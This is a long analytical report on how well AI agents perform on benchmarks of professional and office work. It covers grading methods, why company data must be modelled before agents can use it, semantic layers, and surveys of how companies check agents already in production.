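*APEX-Agents* (2026) presents the opposite problem for the simple claim, because an agent can score well on it even though its 480 tasks come from investment banking, law and management consulting, fields known for requiring judgement. The agent works in one of 33 simulated workplaces, which contain an average of 166 files each. The experts who wrote the tasks estimated that one would take a person 1.8 hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had reached 75.5% by late September 2026 on *APEX Benchmarks*, the leaderboards run by Mercor, the company that made the test.

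Mercor has similar benchmarks for accounting and software engineering. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on the banking, law and consulting tasks, 67.6% on software and 61.8% on accounting. The margins of error are between 4 and 6 points, too wide to conclude that the model is better at law than at programming. But software did not score clearly higher than the other fields, as it should have if professional work as such were the obstacle.

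The form of the tasks explains much of this. Each prompt states exactly what the agent has to produce, and in 422 of the 480 cases that is only a message. One task asks for the price-earnings ratio of a company's shares, rounded to two decimal places. The agent has to find the right figures among the files, but a program could mark its answer instantly. *APEX-Agents* therefore mostly tests checkable work, in fields that also include much work whose quality people have to judge. The high scores are evidence against the idea that agents can't do business tasks, but they are little evidence of whether an agent could advise a client on a merger.

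The tasks also have only about four marking criteria each. An agent that meets each criterion 93% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all four in 75% of tasks. With 20 criteria, it would meet them all in only 23%. The same agent can therefore score very differently depending on how finely the work is divided into criteria.

### Problems that nobody mentioned

The tax edition of Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests whether an agent can help a client who doesn't know what to ask, as is often the case. It has 50 assignments, such as preparing a return, reviewing an earlier filing or advising on a decision. The median assignment has 30 files.

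In one of them, Anna wants to sell an apartment she moved out of in August 2024, and asks whether closing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. US law exempts up to $250,000 of the profit from tax if the owner has lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly answered that both dates satisfy this rule.

But the answer left out a deadline. If Anna sells at the end of August 2027, the five-year period starts in August 2022, and she lived in the apartment for exactly two years of it. If she sells any later, she will have lived there for less than two years of the period and could lose the exemption. Sales sometimes fall through, so a good adviser would mention this. GPT-6 Astra failed to mention the deadline in all five of its attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in all five.

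In another assignment, an industrial silo-services company assumes that it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, so it may owe tax in the others. The log is in the folder, so this knowledge isn't strictly hidden, but the agent has to realise that a list of job sites matters for a tax question.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of its attempts. Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% and Opus 5.5 passed 9.2%. If every assignment had five attempts, as Anna's did, these are 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, so the order is weak evidence of which model is better. The rates are low partly because an attempt must meet at least 95% of the criteria to pass. Surge AI also sells training data and expert labour to AI developers, so a test that shows much room for improvement helps it advertise those services.

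These results are surprising given the index by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, which gave tax preparers 71 points out of 100 for how feasible it would be to train AI on their tasks. Developers may not have trained AI on tax work as much as they could. It's also possible that the index covers the routine part of the job, while *DAYJOB* covers the part for which clients pay an adviser.

The example of Anna shows that an answer can be easy to check only because an expert has already decided what to look for. Almost anybody can mark whether an answer "mentions the August 2027 deadline", but it took expertise to know that this line belonged in the rubric. Problems that a company's own experts overlook will be missing from its rubric.

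### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures whether a paying client would accept an AI's work on real freelance projects. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each result with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

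When the index appeared, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the top score had risen to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Newer models have come out since. Some of the rise may come from improvements in the set-up as well as the models. Each project could run for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised the work as a demanding client might, after which the first agent revised it.

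Fable 5 made a much better model than earlier AI systems for a client who wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, but up close the prongs were crudely rounded. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen. A grader has to open the project in the right program and look around to notice this. An AI judge that the researchers had adjusted to match human verdicts on older AI models put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human graders put it at 6.25%.

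The Center for AI Safety points to a similar but smaller problem with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. GDPval's automatic grader agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included results from several other tests of professional work but no GDPval score.

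The automation rate is a strict measure because the AI has to match work that a client paid a professional to do. Agents could save freelancers time on many of the other 84% of projects, just as Epoch's employees could use parts of a report that scored 65%. But the automation rate is the relevant figure for a client who wants to send a brief and get back a finished product.

### Do small errors add up?

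A popular explanation for failures on long tasks is compounding error. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a single wrong step spoils the result, it will complete a 20-step task 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) and a 40-step task 13% of the time. On this view, an agent's success at office work depends only on the number of steps, as it would for any other kind of work.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. If it corrected nine errors out of ten, only 0.5% of steps would stay wrong, and it would complete 20 steps in 90% of its attempts. Checkability can therefore help an agent while it works, even if it made no difference to training. A failed test lets a coding agent correct an error before it affects later steps. A mistaken reading of a contract may stay in the work until the end, so the same 5% error rate does far more damage.

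If errors compound, success should also fall as tasks get longer. In the Remote Labor Index, however, the automation rate stays flat or rises slightly with the time that the professional needed. This is limited evidence against compounding, because a person's hours are a poor measure of an agent's steps. An agent can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly. Success rates were also low throughout, which makes a decline hard to detect. Still, the result needs explaining if length is the main problem. The Center for AI Safety notes that in coding, longer tasks do tend to be harder for AI.

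Random slips should also differ from one attempt to the next and from one model to another. In Anna's case, the results didn't vary between attempts, since one model missed the deadline all five times and the other never did. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports a broader pattern in a test where agents had to apply company policies. When two models from different developers failed the same task, they had at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka, which sells evaluation services, concludes that current models misread such policies in the same ways. A mistake in the answer key would also produce identical "errors", so the key should be checked before anyone accepts this explanation. But independent slips can't easily explain the pattern, and if Toloka is right, having one model check another's work will help less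 than a company might hope.

### Missing context

Another explanation is that agents don't have the information they need, or can't find it. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test with 91 tasks from projects that last several weeks. Agents have to find the relevant facts in thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the test, met all the criteria in only 3% of the tasks, and no model met even half the criteria in 31 tasks.

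The amount of material alone doesn't explain such results. The leading agents passed about three quarters of the tasks in *APEX-Agents*, where workplaces have an average of 166 files, but about a tenth of the tax assignments, which have a median of 30. Different pass marks account for some of the gap. But an agent asked for a price-earnings ratio is told what to look for, while one given a folder of tax documents has to find out what is wrong with them. More complete records would help more with the first task than with the second.

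In Epoch's trial, too, the models had about the same context as a new employee, and that wasn't enough for them to do an employee's work. But a new employee can ask colleagues and gradually learn what the organisation likes, whereas the models had a single attempt. Fable 5.1's cluttered graphic is stronger evidence that context isn't enough, because the model had received many examples of Epoch's style and still didn't draw the right conclusion from them. Similarly, in *SWE-CoWork*, agents that received all the requirements at the start passed more tests but didn't complete more assignments. Context seems to matter a lot for how much of a task an agent gets right, and less for whether the whole result is fit to use.

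### Plain difficulty

Some of these tasks may just be hard. The level of a score is weak evidence of whether they are, because people who build benchmarks look for tasks that current models fail. A new benchmark that the best models already passed would attract little attention. For *APEX-Agents*, experts tried their tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revised them in response.

Snorkel AI has compiled results for other benchmarks, which give a rough idea of how much the choice of test matters. On seven coding benchmarks, the best scores range from 16.6% to 64.8%, with a median of 42.7%. On seven benchmarks of business and office work, they range from 15.8% to 46.0%, with a median of 25.1%. So agents tend to score higher in programming, which fits the claim. But the spread within programming is much larger than the difference between the medians, and choosing a few different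 benchmarks could shrink or enlarge that difference. Some of the scores also come from older models.

Comparing one model with the next is more informative, because the test stays the same. OpenAI's announcement lets readers compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says it trained specifically for professional environments.

| Test, from OpenAI's announcement | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Change (points) |
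|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Professional | 18.1 | 41.4 | +23.3 |
| Internal database migration tasks | Programming | 42.7 | 63.9 | +21.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming | 37.3 | 57.9 | +20.6 |
| Internal data science tasks | Professional | 30.5 | 40.9 | +10.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Mixed | 53.6 | 59.3 | +5.7 |
| Internal design tasks | Professional | 47.4 | 50.0 | +2.6 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Programming | 72.7 | 74.1 | +1.4 |

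The largest gain came in professional work, so no general barrier holds agents back outside programming. The small gain in design is consistent with the idea that work that depends on taste is harder to train on. But the smallest gain was in programming, on a test where the older model was already doing well. Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's internal tests, and the table would be stronger evidence if it were clear how OpenAI marks the design tasks. At most, the table supports the training claim for some professional tasks.

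Grading people's work in the same way would be a better test of how difficult the tasks are. METR did this for code, and the code's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. If experienced tax advisers also missed the 95% threshold on most of the *DAYJOB* assignments, a pass rate of 10.8% would look much less like a weakness specific to AI.

### How easy grading distorts the picture

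What people know about agents depends on which tasks have benchmarks. Lu and colleagues cite Wang and others (2026), who matched 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to the 1,016 occupations in a US government database. Wang and others found that agent development centres on programming and fits poorly with the occupations where most people work and most economic value is produced. Lu and colleagues compared more than 90 benchmarks and found that most use only one marking method per task, whereas companies usually need several.

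Researchers understandably favor programming tasks. Code repositories contain finished work along with its tests, so researchers can collect thousands of tasks without paying an expert to mark them. An office task needs a rubric, realistic documents and somebody who knows the field. As a result, evidence about programming is plentiful and precise, while there is hardly any for many occupations. Readers can easily mistake weak evidence that agents succeed in an occupation for evidence that they fail.

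Benchmarks usually overstate how well an agent would do a whole job, because of the tasks chosen for them. Suppose a credit controller spends 60% of the week on work that a program can check, such as matching payments to invoices, and 40% on deciding how to treat difficult customers. Suppose also that an agent handles 80% of the checkable cases well and 30% of the others. It would score 80% on a benchmark of checkable cases, but would do only 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%, or 60%, of the week's work well. The benchmark doesn't show this difference, because the score would still be 80% if the agent handled every difficult customer badly.

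Turning a piece of work into a gradable task can also remove the hard part. A client might ask a banker whether a company is a good buy. To make that gradable, somebody first has to decide that the price-earnings ratio matters, which company to look at and how to round the answer. The agent then only has to find the figures and divide. *Agents' Last Exam* avoids some of this by using long tasks from experts, but it also includes only tasks with a verifiable outcome. Sun and colleagues argue that agents' benchmark results have not led to wider use in many professions largely because benchmarks don't measure real work. Their own benchmark can correct this for jobs such as circuit layout, but not for jobs whose outcome nobody can verify.

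Researchers disagree about which fields a benchmark should cover. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval and *Agents' Last Exam* for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from the government's list of occupations. They would rather test the fields where the most capable models matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, finance, law and software engineering. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate.

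In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra led GDPx with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. On Epoch's office tasks, Fable led Astra by 17 points. Safety filters lowered both models' GDPx scores by blocking some biology and cybersecurity tasks. Kan and colleagues describe Astra as bad at software engineering, even though it came first overall on GDPx. A company that wants an agent for its accounts department can't rely on either ranking, and would learn more by grading an agent's work on 50 of its own past cases by hand.

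## Why company data must be modelled before an agent can use them

To grade an agent on past cases, a company needs right answers to compare with the agent's, and some questions have more than one. Suppose a sales director asks what share of its customers the company lost last quarter. Before a program can calculate this, somebody has to decide what counts as a customer and what counts as losing one. These decisions are part of the company's data model.

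### What a data model decides

Designing a data model mostly means answering five questions:

1. Entities: what things does the company keep records about? A customer could be a firm, a branch or a contract.
2. Events: what happens to these things, and when? The company could lose a customer on the day the firm gives notice, the day the contract ends or the day of the last payment.
3. Rows: what does one row of a table stand for? A sales table could have one row per order or one row per item ordered.
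4. Links: which records in different systems belong together? The sales system and the billing system may use different numbers for the same firm.
5. Measures: what is the formula for each figure, and what does it leave out? The loss of customers might or might not include firms on a free trial.

*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) gives examples from car dealerships. One table has a row for each repair order, and another has a row for each line of the order, such as an oil change or new brake pads. An agent that counts repair orders by counting rows in the second table gets a number that is too high, three times too high if the average order has three lines. An agent can also follow a link that the company doesn't use, or include warranty work in the revenue from paying customers.

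Agents usually answer such questions by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The database returns an error if the query names a column that doesn't exist, but it returns a normal-looking number if the query counts the wrong rows.

Suppose the sales director's company has 1,000 customer records, of which 60 are duplicates, so it has 940 customers. During the quarter 80 records lapse, but 30 of them are duplicates of customers that stayed. The company has therefore lost 50 customers, which paid $0.4 million of its $20 million yearly revenue.

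| Way of counting | Calculation | Loss | A question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| By record | 80 ÷ 1,000 | 8.0% | How much of the customer database went out of use? |
| By firm | 50 ÷ 940 | 5.3% | How many of our customers left? |
| By revenue | $0.4m ÷ $20m | 2.0% | How much income do we have to replace? |

All three queries run without an error, and which one is right depends only on the purpose of the question. The revenue figure is the lowest because the firms that left paid an average of $8,000 a year, compared with about $21,300 across all 940 firms.

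An agent could find many of the duplicates itself by comparing addresses or tax numbers. But it couldn't tell from the data whether two records with the same tax number are duplicates or two branches with separate contracts, which the sales team treats as two customers on purpose.

### Why the model is partly in people's heads

Companies set up their systems to send invoices and ship goods, and the people who use them learn what the records mean by asking colleagues. Answering a question is much quicker than documenting the answer, so the answers often go unrecorded. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) lists decisions that senior analysts make from memory each time if nobody has written them down. For example, "region" may mean where the customer lives or where the shop is, and stock means the latest daily count, so adding up the daily counts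 gives a meaningless total. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) mentions a convention that is even harder to notice, in which an empty field means "applies to everything", although a newcomer would read it as "unknown".

The reasons for exceptions are harder to recover. A billing system needs the amount of a discount to produce the invoice, but it doesn't need the reason, so there may be no field for it. If there is a field, it may offer only a fixed list of reasons, and a busy salesperson picks the closest one. A year later, an agent can see from the record that a customer got 10% off, but not whether the next customer should get the same.

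*Living Context Graphs* (2026) presents a system that reads a database's tables and describes every column and the links between tables. These first descriptions lack the formulas for measures, the conventions for reports, the company's own meanings for common words and the exceptions. Software cannot work these out from the database alone, so the system has to learn them later from use and correction.

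### Era by Eon

*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested how much unwritten facts hinder current agents, using an invented financial-technology company. A program generated the company's 250 customers, 2,500 sales deals, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls, and the agents read them through simulated versions of common business products. In this test, other data always imply the unwritten facts, so an agent can in principle work them out.

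In one question, the agent has to find the service credit (a discount for poor service) owed to a customer, Dovewood Analytics. The contract record shows 0%, but on a recorded call Dovewood's account manager promised five percentage points for every month of the contract in which the customer had opened an urgent support ticket, up to a maximum of 15. Dovewood opened urgent tickets in four months, which would make 20 points, so the maximum applies and the right answer is 15%. The agent also has to give the month the credit starts and the number of months it covers.

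Four of the eight questions depend on a remark like this one. In three others, several records seem to hold the answer and the agent has to pick the right one. For example, a customer received three renewal offers, but only one price was still valid on the day the customer signed. In the remaining question, the agent has to work out from an old report how the company calculates a salesperson's committed sales, then repeat the calculation on today's records.

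The researchers combined six models with two agent programs, one of which could run code, and gave each of the 12 agents three attempts at every question. For comparison, they gave the agents one attempt at each of 27 questions whose rules are all in the question or a document. The table shows the four strongest models with the program that could run code.

| Model, from Gruenbaum and colleagues | Rules stated (of 27) | Hidden knowledge (of 24) |
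|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 2 |

The four models score nearly the same on questions that state the rules, but their scores differ widely when the question hides a fact. Code explains much of the similarity on the stated-rule questions, where it raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 8 to 24. It did not help Astra or Fable 5.1 on the hidden-knowledge questions. Astra got 12 attempts right with code and 13 without, and Fable 5.1 got 15 with code and 18 without.

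The agents were correct in 54 of 144 attempts when the hidden knowledge was a remark on a call, but in only 8 of 108 when they had to pick the right one of several records. On two of the record questions, the 12 agents together were right once in 72 attempts. The four agents built on Fable 5.1 and Astra searched least on these two questions, averaging 7 to 17 tool calls compared with 17 to 109 on the others. They never declined to answer either question, so a user would have had no warning that the answer was wrong.

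These results all come from one generated company, and Gruenbaum and colleagues did not measure how well people do. The question about renewal offers is also less clear-cut than its scoring suggests. A real supplier might honour an offer a week after it expired, so a careful employee would ask to see the signed copy.

### The same task with and without the missing fact

Gruenbaum and colleagues did not rerun their agents with the missing facts supplied, though they name this as the next step. Their two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so the gap in scores doesn't isolate the effect of hidden knowledge.

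Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, made the cleaner comparison on 15 other tasks. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task five times with a short file of private conventions, such as dividing by a baseline of 235 instead of 240, and five times with the same instructions but no file. It passed 68.0% of its attempts with the file and 0% without it. On one task the researchers also tried a plausible file with wrong conventions, and the agent failed all five attempts.

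The 0% is unsurprising because the researchers chose conventions that nobody could guess. The failures with the file are more informative, because the agent had everything it needed and still failed almost a third of its attempts. A second agent, running the weaker Qwen3.6-Plus, passed only 22.7% with the file. The files also contained some ready-made calculation tools, which may account for part of the gain.

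### BIRD and Spider 2.0

Earlier benchmarks mostly supplied the hidden knowledge in writing. In BIRD, a 2023 benchmark in which models turn questions into SQL, each question comes with a sentence of evidence from an expert, such as what a code in a column means. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev, this evidence raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.88% to 54.89% and human accuracy from 72.37% to 92.96%, almost the same gain in percentage points. People need the missing facts as much as models do, so a low score without them isn't a weakness specific to AI.

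XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* applied the same kind of task to much larger databases, often with more than 1,000 columns. Scores on both benchmarks have since risen a great deal. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores as of late September 2026 were 82.4% on BIRD and 96.7% on Spider 2.0-Snow, the main version of Spider 2.0. The best score on Spider 2.0-Snow at release was 23.8%.

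A database's size is therefore no longer much of an obstacle if somebody has documented it. XLANG Lab says Spider 2.0-Snow includes well-prepared documentation, and Tomitsuka and colleagues point out that most of its questions use public datasets that tutorials and textbooks explain. Such materials rarely cover a company's own tables.

### Building tables and pipelines

Agents can also do some of the modelling work themselves, by preparing tables for reports. ELT-Bench tests this with 100 tasks in which the agent has to extract data from several systems, load them into a warehouse (a central database for analysis) and transform them into the tables that the task describes.

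*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same agent program. The success rate rose from 37% to 96% for extracting and loading data, and from 1% to 22.66% for transforming them. An agent usually needs to know what a column means to calculate a new one from it, but not to copy it.

The benchmark caused some of the remaining failures. Zanoli and colleagues examined 81 failed tasks and found at least one benchmark fault, such as a vague description or a wrong answer key, in 82.7% of them. After they corrected what they could, the same agent's success rate was 32.51%. They deleted 30 columns because no reasonable reading of the task led to the official answer and human experts disagreed about the right answer. Still, the agent was responsible for about two thirds of the wrong columns. Sonnet 4.5 is now an old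 model, so current agents probably do better.

Agents score higher when the task states exactly what is meant. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from code that engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent had written for real use. For each task, experts changed the correct program, and a language model then revised the task and its test data until the changed program gave a different result from the correct one. The best of 16 models scored 74.9 out of 100, a score that includes some credit for good working habits such as checking the output.

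*Argo-Bench* tests agents on a 235-table data warehouse for a simulated food delivery company in New York. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, fully solved 34.8% of the 210 tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how discounts affected members and non-members. Members whose card is declined keep their benefits for seven days and then lose them, but their contract stays in the records for weeks. In 24 failed attempts, the agent used the contract dates to determine who was a member. Seven of these attempts had every other figure right to within a few dollars.

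Only three attempts succeeded. In these, the agents worked out membership from the billing history and compared the result with the orders on which customers had received a member's benefit. One of these agents had begun with the contract dates too, but it started again after finding 1,057 orders on which supposed members had received no benefit. No document stated the seven-day rule, but a careful agent could discover it.

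The test by Tomitsuka and colleagues, who work for the data software vendor TextQL, leaves out old tables that overlap with current ones and figures that disagree between systems. Their consultants called this the biggest difference from real customers' warehouses. If the test included such conflicts, the right answer would depend on "undocumented conventions" and there could be no clear answer key. Benchmarks that programs can grade thus tend to exclude the conflicts that data modelling is meant to resolve, so good scores on them are weak evidence that an agent can handle those conflicts.

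*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) provides evidence against attributing too many of agents' failures to poorly modelled data. The best agent in its tests answered 57% of questions correctly on the first attempt, and 90% of failures came from a wrong plan or a faulty implementation. Few came from choosing the wrong data. Some of the wrong plans may have come from misunderstanding the data, but many failures would probably remain even with perfect documentation.

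### Missing facts and difficult judgements

A missing fact is a different obstacle from quality that is hard to judge. Once the sales director explains that "customer" means a firm, anybody can check that the answer is 5.3%. Deciding which wavering customers deserve a discount is difficult even when the records are complete, because the results take months to show.

The two can look alike to someone who sees only the result. In another *Argo-Bench* task, the agent had to cut $9.6 million from the company's courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra carefully estimated where the bonuses bought the fewest hours of work and cut them there. But the company pays these bonuses to avoid expensive surge pay at busy times, so the plan lost $86,281, while cutting bonuses equally everywhere would have saved $0.40 million. A manager reading this result might conclude that the agent has poor business judgement.

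Missing information was part of the problem. When the prompt explained what the bonuses were for and mentioned an experiment hidden in the data, the average score across all the models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7 out of 100. Even without this information, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the connection with surge pay and saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million. Better documentation and a better agent can therefore sometimes substitute for each other.

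### Checks that repeat the mistake

Missing facts also weaken the checks that make a task easy for an agent. Whoever writes a check has to assume what the records mean, and if the agent makes the same wrong assumption, its wrong answer passes. Suppose the company tests the agent's figure for lost customers with a second query that also counts customer records. Both queries give 8%, so the agent passes, but the test would reject the correct answer of 5.3%. Training on this test would teach the agent to count records instead of firms. Krentsel and colleagues would call this a requirement gap, because nobody wrote down that a customer means a firm.

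Such mistakes are common in published tests. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026), experts checked the questions and official answers of two benchmarks and found faults in 52.8% of the questions in a subset of BIRD and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public SQL answers. XLANG Lab has since updated the Spider answers, so the second figure may no longer apply.

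One BIRD question asks for the number of pupils in grades 1 through 12. The expert's evidence sentence equates these grades with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten, so BIRD marks the count that includes kindergarten as correct and rejects the right one. When Jin and colleagues corrected a sample of 100 questions, the score of one of the 16 agents they tested rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first.

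A wrong figure can also mislead the people who judge the agent's other work. Suppose the agent proposes a $0.5 million campaign to keep customers. The average record brings in $20,000 a year, so 80 lapsed records look like $1.6 million of lost revenue, and even an excellent judge of campaigns may approve the plan. But the firms that left paid only $0.4 million a year, so the campaign would have cost more than a year of their payments even if it had kept all of them.

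The best protection is to check against different records. If the company compared its list of lapsed customers with this month's payments, it would find 30 firms on the list that are still paying. The successful agents in the membership task similarly compared billing records with orders.

### Writing the definitions down

The usual remedy is a semantic layer, a shared description of what the tables contain and how the company calculates each measure. Rumiantsau and Fokeev asked three models 100 questions about a sample retail database, first giving them only the column names and types, then adding a semantic layer of about two pages (four kilobytes). Accuracy rose from 45.5–50.5% to 67.7–68.7%, and the differences between the models were not significant in either case.

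The researchers work for Cube, which sells semantic layers. They allowed the model only one attempt and didn't let it look at the data first, which probably made the document more valuable. But they cite an experiment by the drug company Bayer, which had no such product to sell. On 60 questions about drug safety, a document explaining the business context raised GPT-4's accuracy from 8.3% to 78.3%.

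Newer models gain less from a semantic layer because they start higher. Rumiantsau and Fokeev also report results from dbt Labs, another vendor, in which a semantic layer raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 90.0% to 98.2% and that of GPT-5.3-Codex from 84.1% to 100%, on data that people had already organised well. With the layer, the models also typically refused questions they couldn't answer, instead of giving confident wrong numbers as they did without it. For a company that can't check every answer, this may matter more than the higher accuracy.

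Most such comparisons test a whole product against no product. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* points out that these products combine written definitions with other aids, including tools for finding the right passage, so a large gain doesn't show that the definitions caused it.

Giving an agent definitions of the data can also lead it to check the data less. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that a semantic layer, which supplies such definitions, halved the number of times weaker agents gave up, but agents that normally investigated the data thoroughly did so less when they had one. The researchers examined 100 answers from these thorough agents that had been right without the layer and were wrong with it. The layer had misled the agent in only 2 of them, but in 25 the agent had stopped checking. For instance, an agent might learn from the layer that a sales table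 lists a price for each product, and never open the table and see that a second column lists discounted prices.

A company can also enforce its definitions. In Pillai's system, a program checks every query before it runs. It rejects queries that use an unapproved formula or link, count repair lines as repairs, leave out a required filter or include data the user is not allowed to see. The model must then correct the query. The required filters and access limits held without exception on all four models Pillai tested, but the system used about five times as many tokens. The check guarantees only that the agent follows the definitions. Pillai generated most of the reference answers from the same definitions, so the test would have missed an error in one of them. Pillai therefore repeated the test on public vehicle-safety data, with answers written separately by hand.

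### Agents that ask

Nobody can write down every definition in advance, so an agent also needs to recognise when something is missing and ask. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo et al.) tested this with ambiguous database tasks that the agent had to clarify in conversation. GPT-5 completed only 8.67% of the 600 tasks in one version of the test and 17.00% in another. GPT-5 is long out of date, and the scores don't measure only the skill of asking, because the agent also had to answer follow-up questions.

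More recent evidence is mixed. Pillai found that even the strongest of the four models sometimes calculated a measure that the company had never defined or failed to ask about an ambiguous one. One task in *Argo-Bench* was to count the location reports that the couriers' app had sent. The app sends one every half hour, but the data warehouse keeps only the hourly ones. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its count didn't establish the number of reports sent, but submitted it anyway. Across all the models, 46 of 47 completed attempts gave the wrong count for every month.

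Asking people questions as they come up takes less work than documenting everything, and the answers become documentation if the company saves them. Somebody then has to keep them up to date, and according to *Data Agents Need a Map* (2026), analysts write definitions more slowly than the data change. The paper also cites research in which notes that agents wrote for themselves did not always help.

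### Recovering the model from code and logs

Some developers think agents will soon do most of this work themselves. Definitions missing from a company's documents may still be in its software. For example, the program that produces the monthly report has to contain some formula for lost customers. Old queries show which tables analysts normally combine, and chat messages often explain why a figure changed.

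OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* describes a system built on this idea. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees* reports that every day OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads the code behind important tables. For each table, it works out what one row stands for, which columns link to other tables, where the data come from and who is responsible for them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI develops six-layer context system to help employees navigate 600 petabytes*, these descriptions of the tables update when the code changes, so nobody has to maintain them. The system also searches chat messages and documents for definitions and stores corrections from earlier conversations.

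In an example from OpenAI, an agent was asked how many logged-in people used ChatGPT's image generator each day. It finished in 82 seconds with its memory, but was still working after more than 22 minutes without it. The example shows that memory made the agent faster, not that it made the answer more accurate. The system also still relies on people, because experts write the descriptions that make up one of its six layers and the memory depends on users noticing mistakes.

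The evidence on accuracy is better. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a system that wrote its own background information by examining the database and its old queries, and reached 81.95% on BIRD, close to the current best. They also cite research in which automatically written background information led to higher scores than BIRD's own expert sentences. In *Era by Eon*, the agents built on Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra recovered the formula behind the old sales report in all 12 of their attempts, while the other eight agents never did. Given this difference between models, the next generation may well recover other kinds of hidden knowledge easily too.

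*Semantic Layer Induction from Raw Telemetry via Hierarchical LLM and RAG Abstraction* (2026) goes further and builds a business description from an application's raw logs, without any human labelling. A model judge rated the results, and its ratings agreed closely with those of human experts (kappa of 0.87). This agreement doesn't establish that the descriptions match a particular company's definitions.

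This approach can only use what a company records. Agents could find the promise to Dovewood because the call was on record, but they could not have found it if the account manager had made it over lunch. Code has another limit, because it shows how somebody once calculated a figure but not whether that figure suits a new question. In the customer-loss example, an agent might find three reports still in use, one that counts records, one that counts firms and one that adds up revenue. It could then show the sales director all three figures with their definitions, or ask what the number is for.

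## Surveys and usage records of working agents

Benchmarks test agents on tasks chosen by researchers. To learn what companies do with agents, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover the 86 systems in production or in a pilot. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, which are now several generations old, so the study is a better guide to how companies check agents than to what agents can do.

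### How companies check their agents

Of the 31 practitioners who said how they evaluate their agent, 74% have people check its output, 52% use a model to judge it and 42% use rules a program can apply. Pan and colleagues write that these systems depend "primarily" on human evaluation. But respondents could choose several methods, so the figures show how common each method is, not how much teams depend on it. With 31 answers, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points even if the sample were random.

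Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no formal benchmark and relied on user feedback, on monitoring the running system, or on A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. Of the other five, one had experts write the answers from scratch, and four assembled theirs from material such as old test cases, logs and support tickets. Some teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling data. A team that makes voice agents could not reuse one benchmark for all its clients, because each client has its own tools and local way of speaking.

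The interviews also show that feedback comes sooner for coding agents than for business agents. Teams with coding agents can compile the code and run the tests, so they improve their agents faster. Another team's agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment by looking up what the insurance covers, reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifying risks. That team learns about mistakes only from their consequences, such as a financial loss or a patient's late approval, and the insurer may have caused the delay rather than the agent.

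Teams without a fast check try to use their experts' time carefully. All the interviewed teams that use a model judge combine it with human review. In two of them, the judge gives each answer a confidence score, and experts review the low-scoring answers plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers get high scores and 5% of those are wrong. Experts who review a random 80 of the 800 will find about 4 of the 40 errors. The company can then roughly estimate how often high-scoring answers are wrong, but the other 36 or so errors still reach users.

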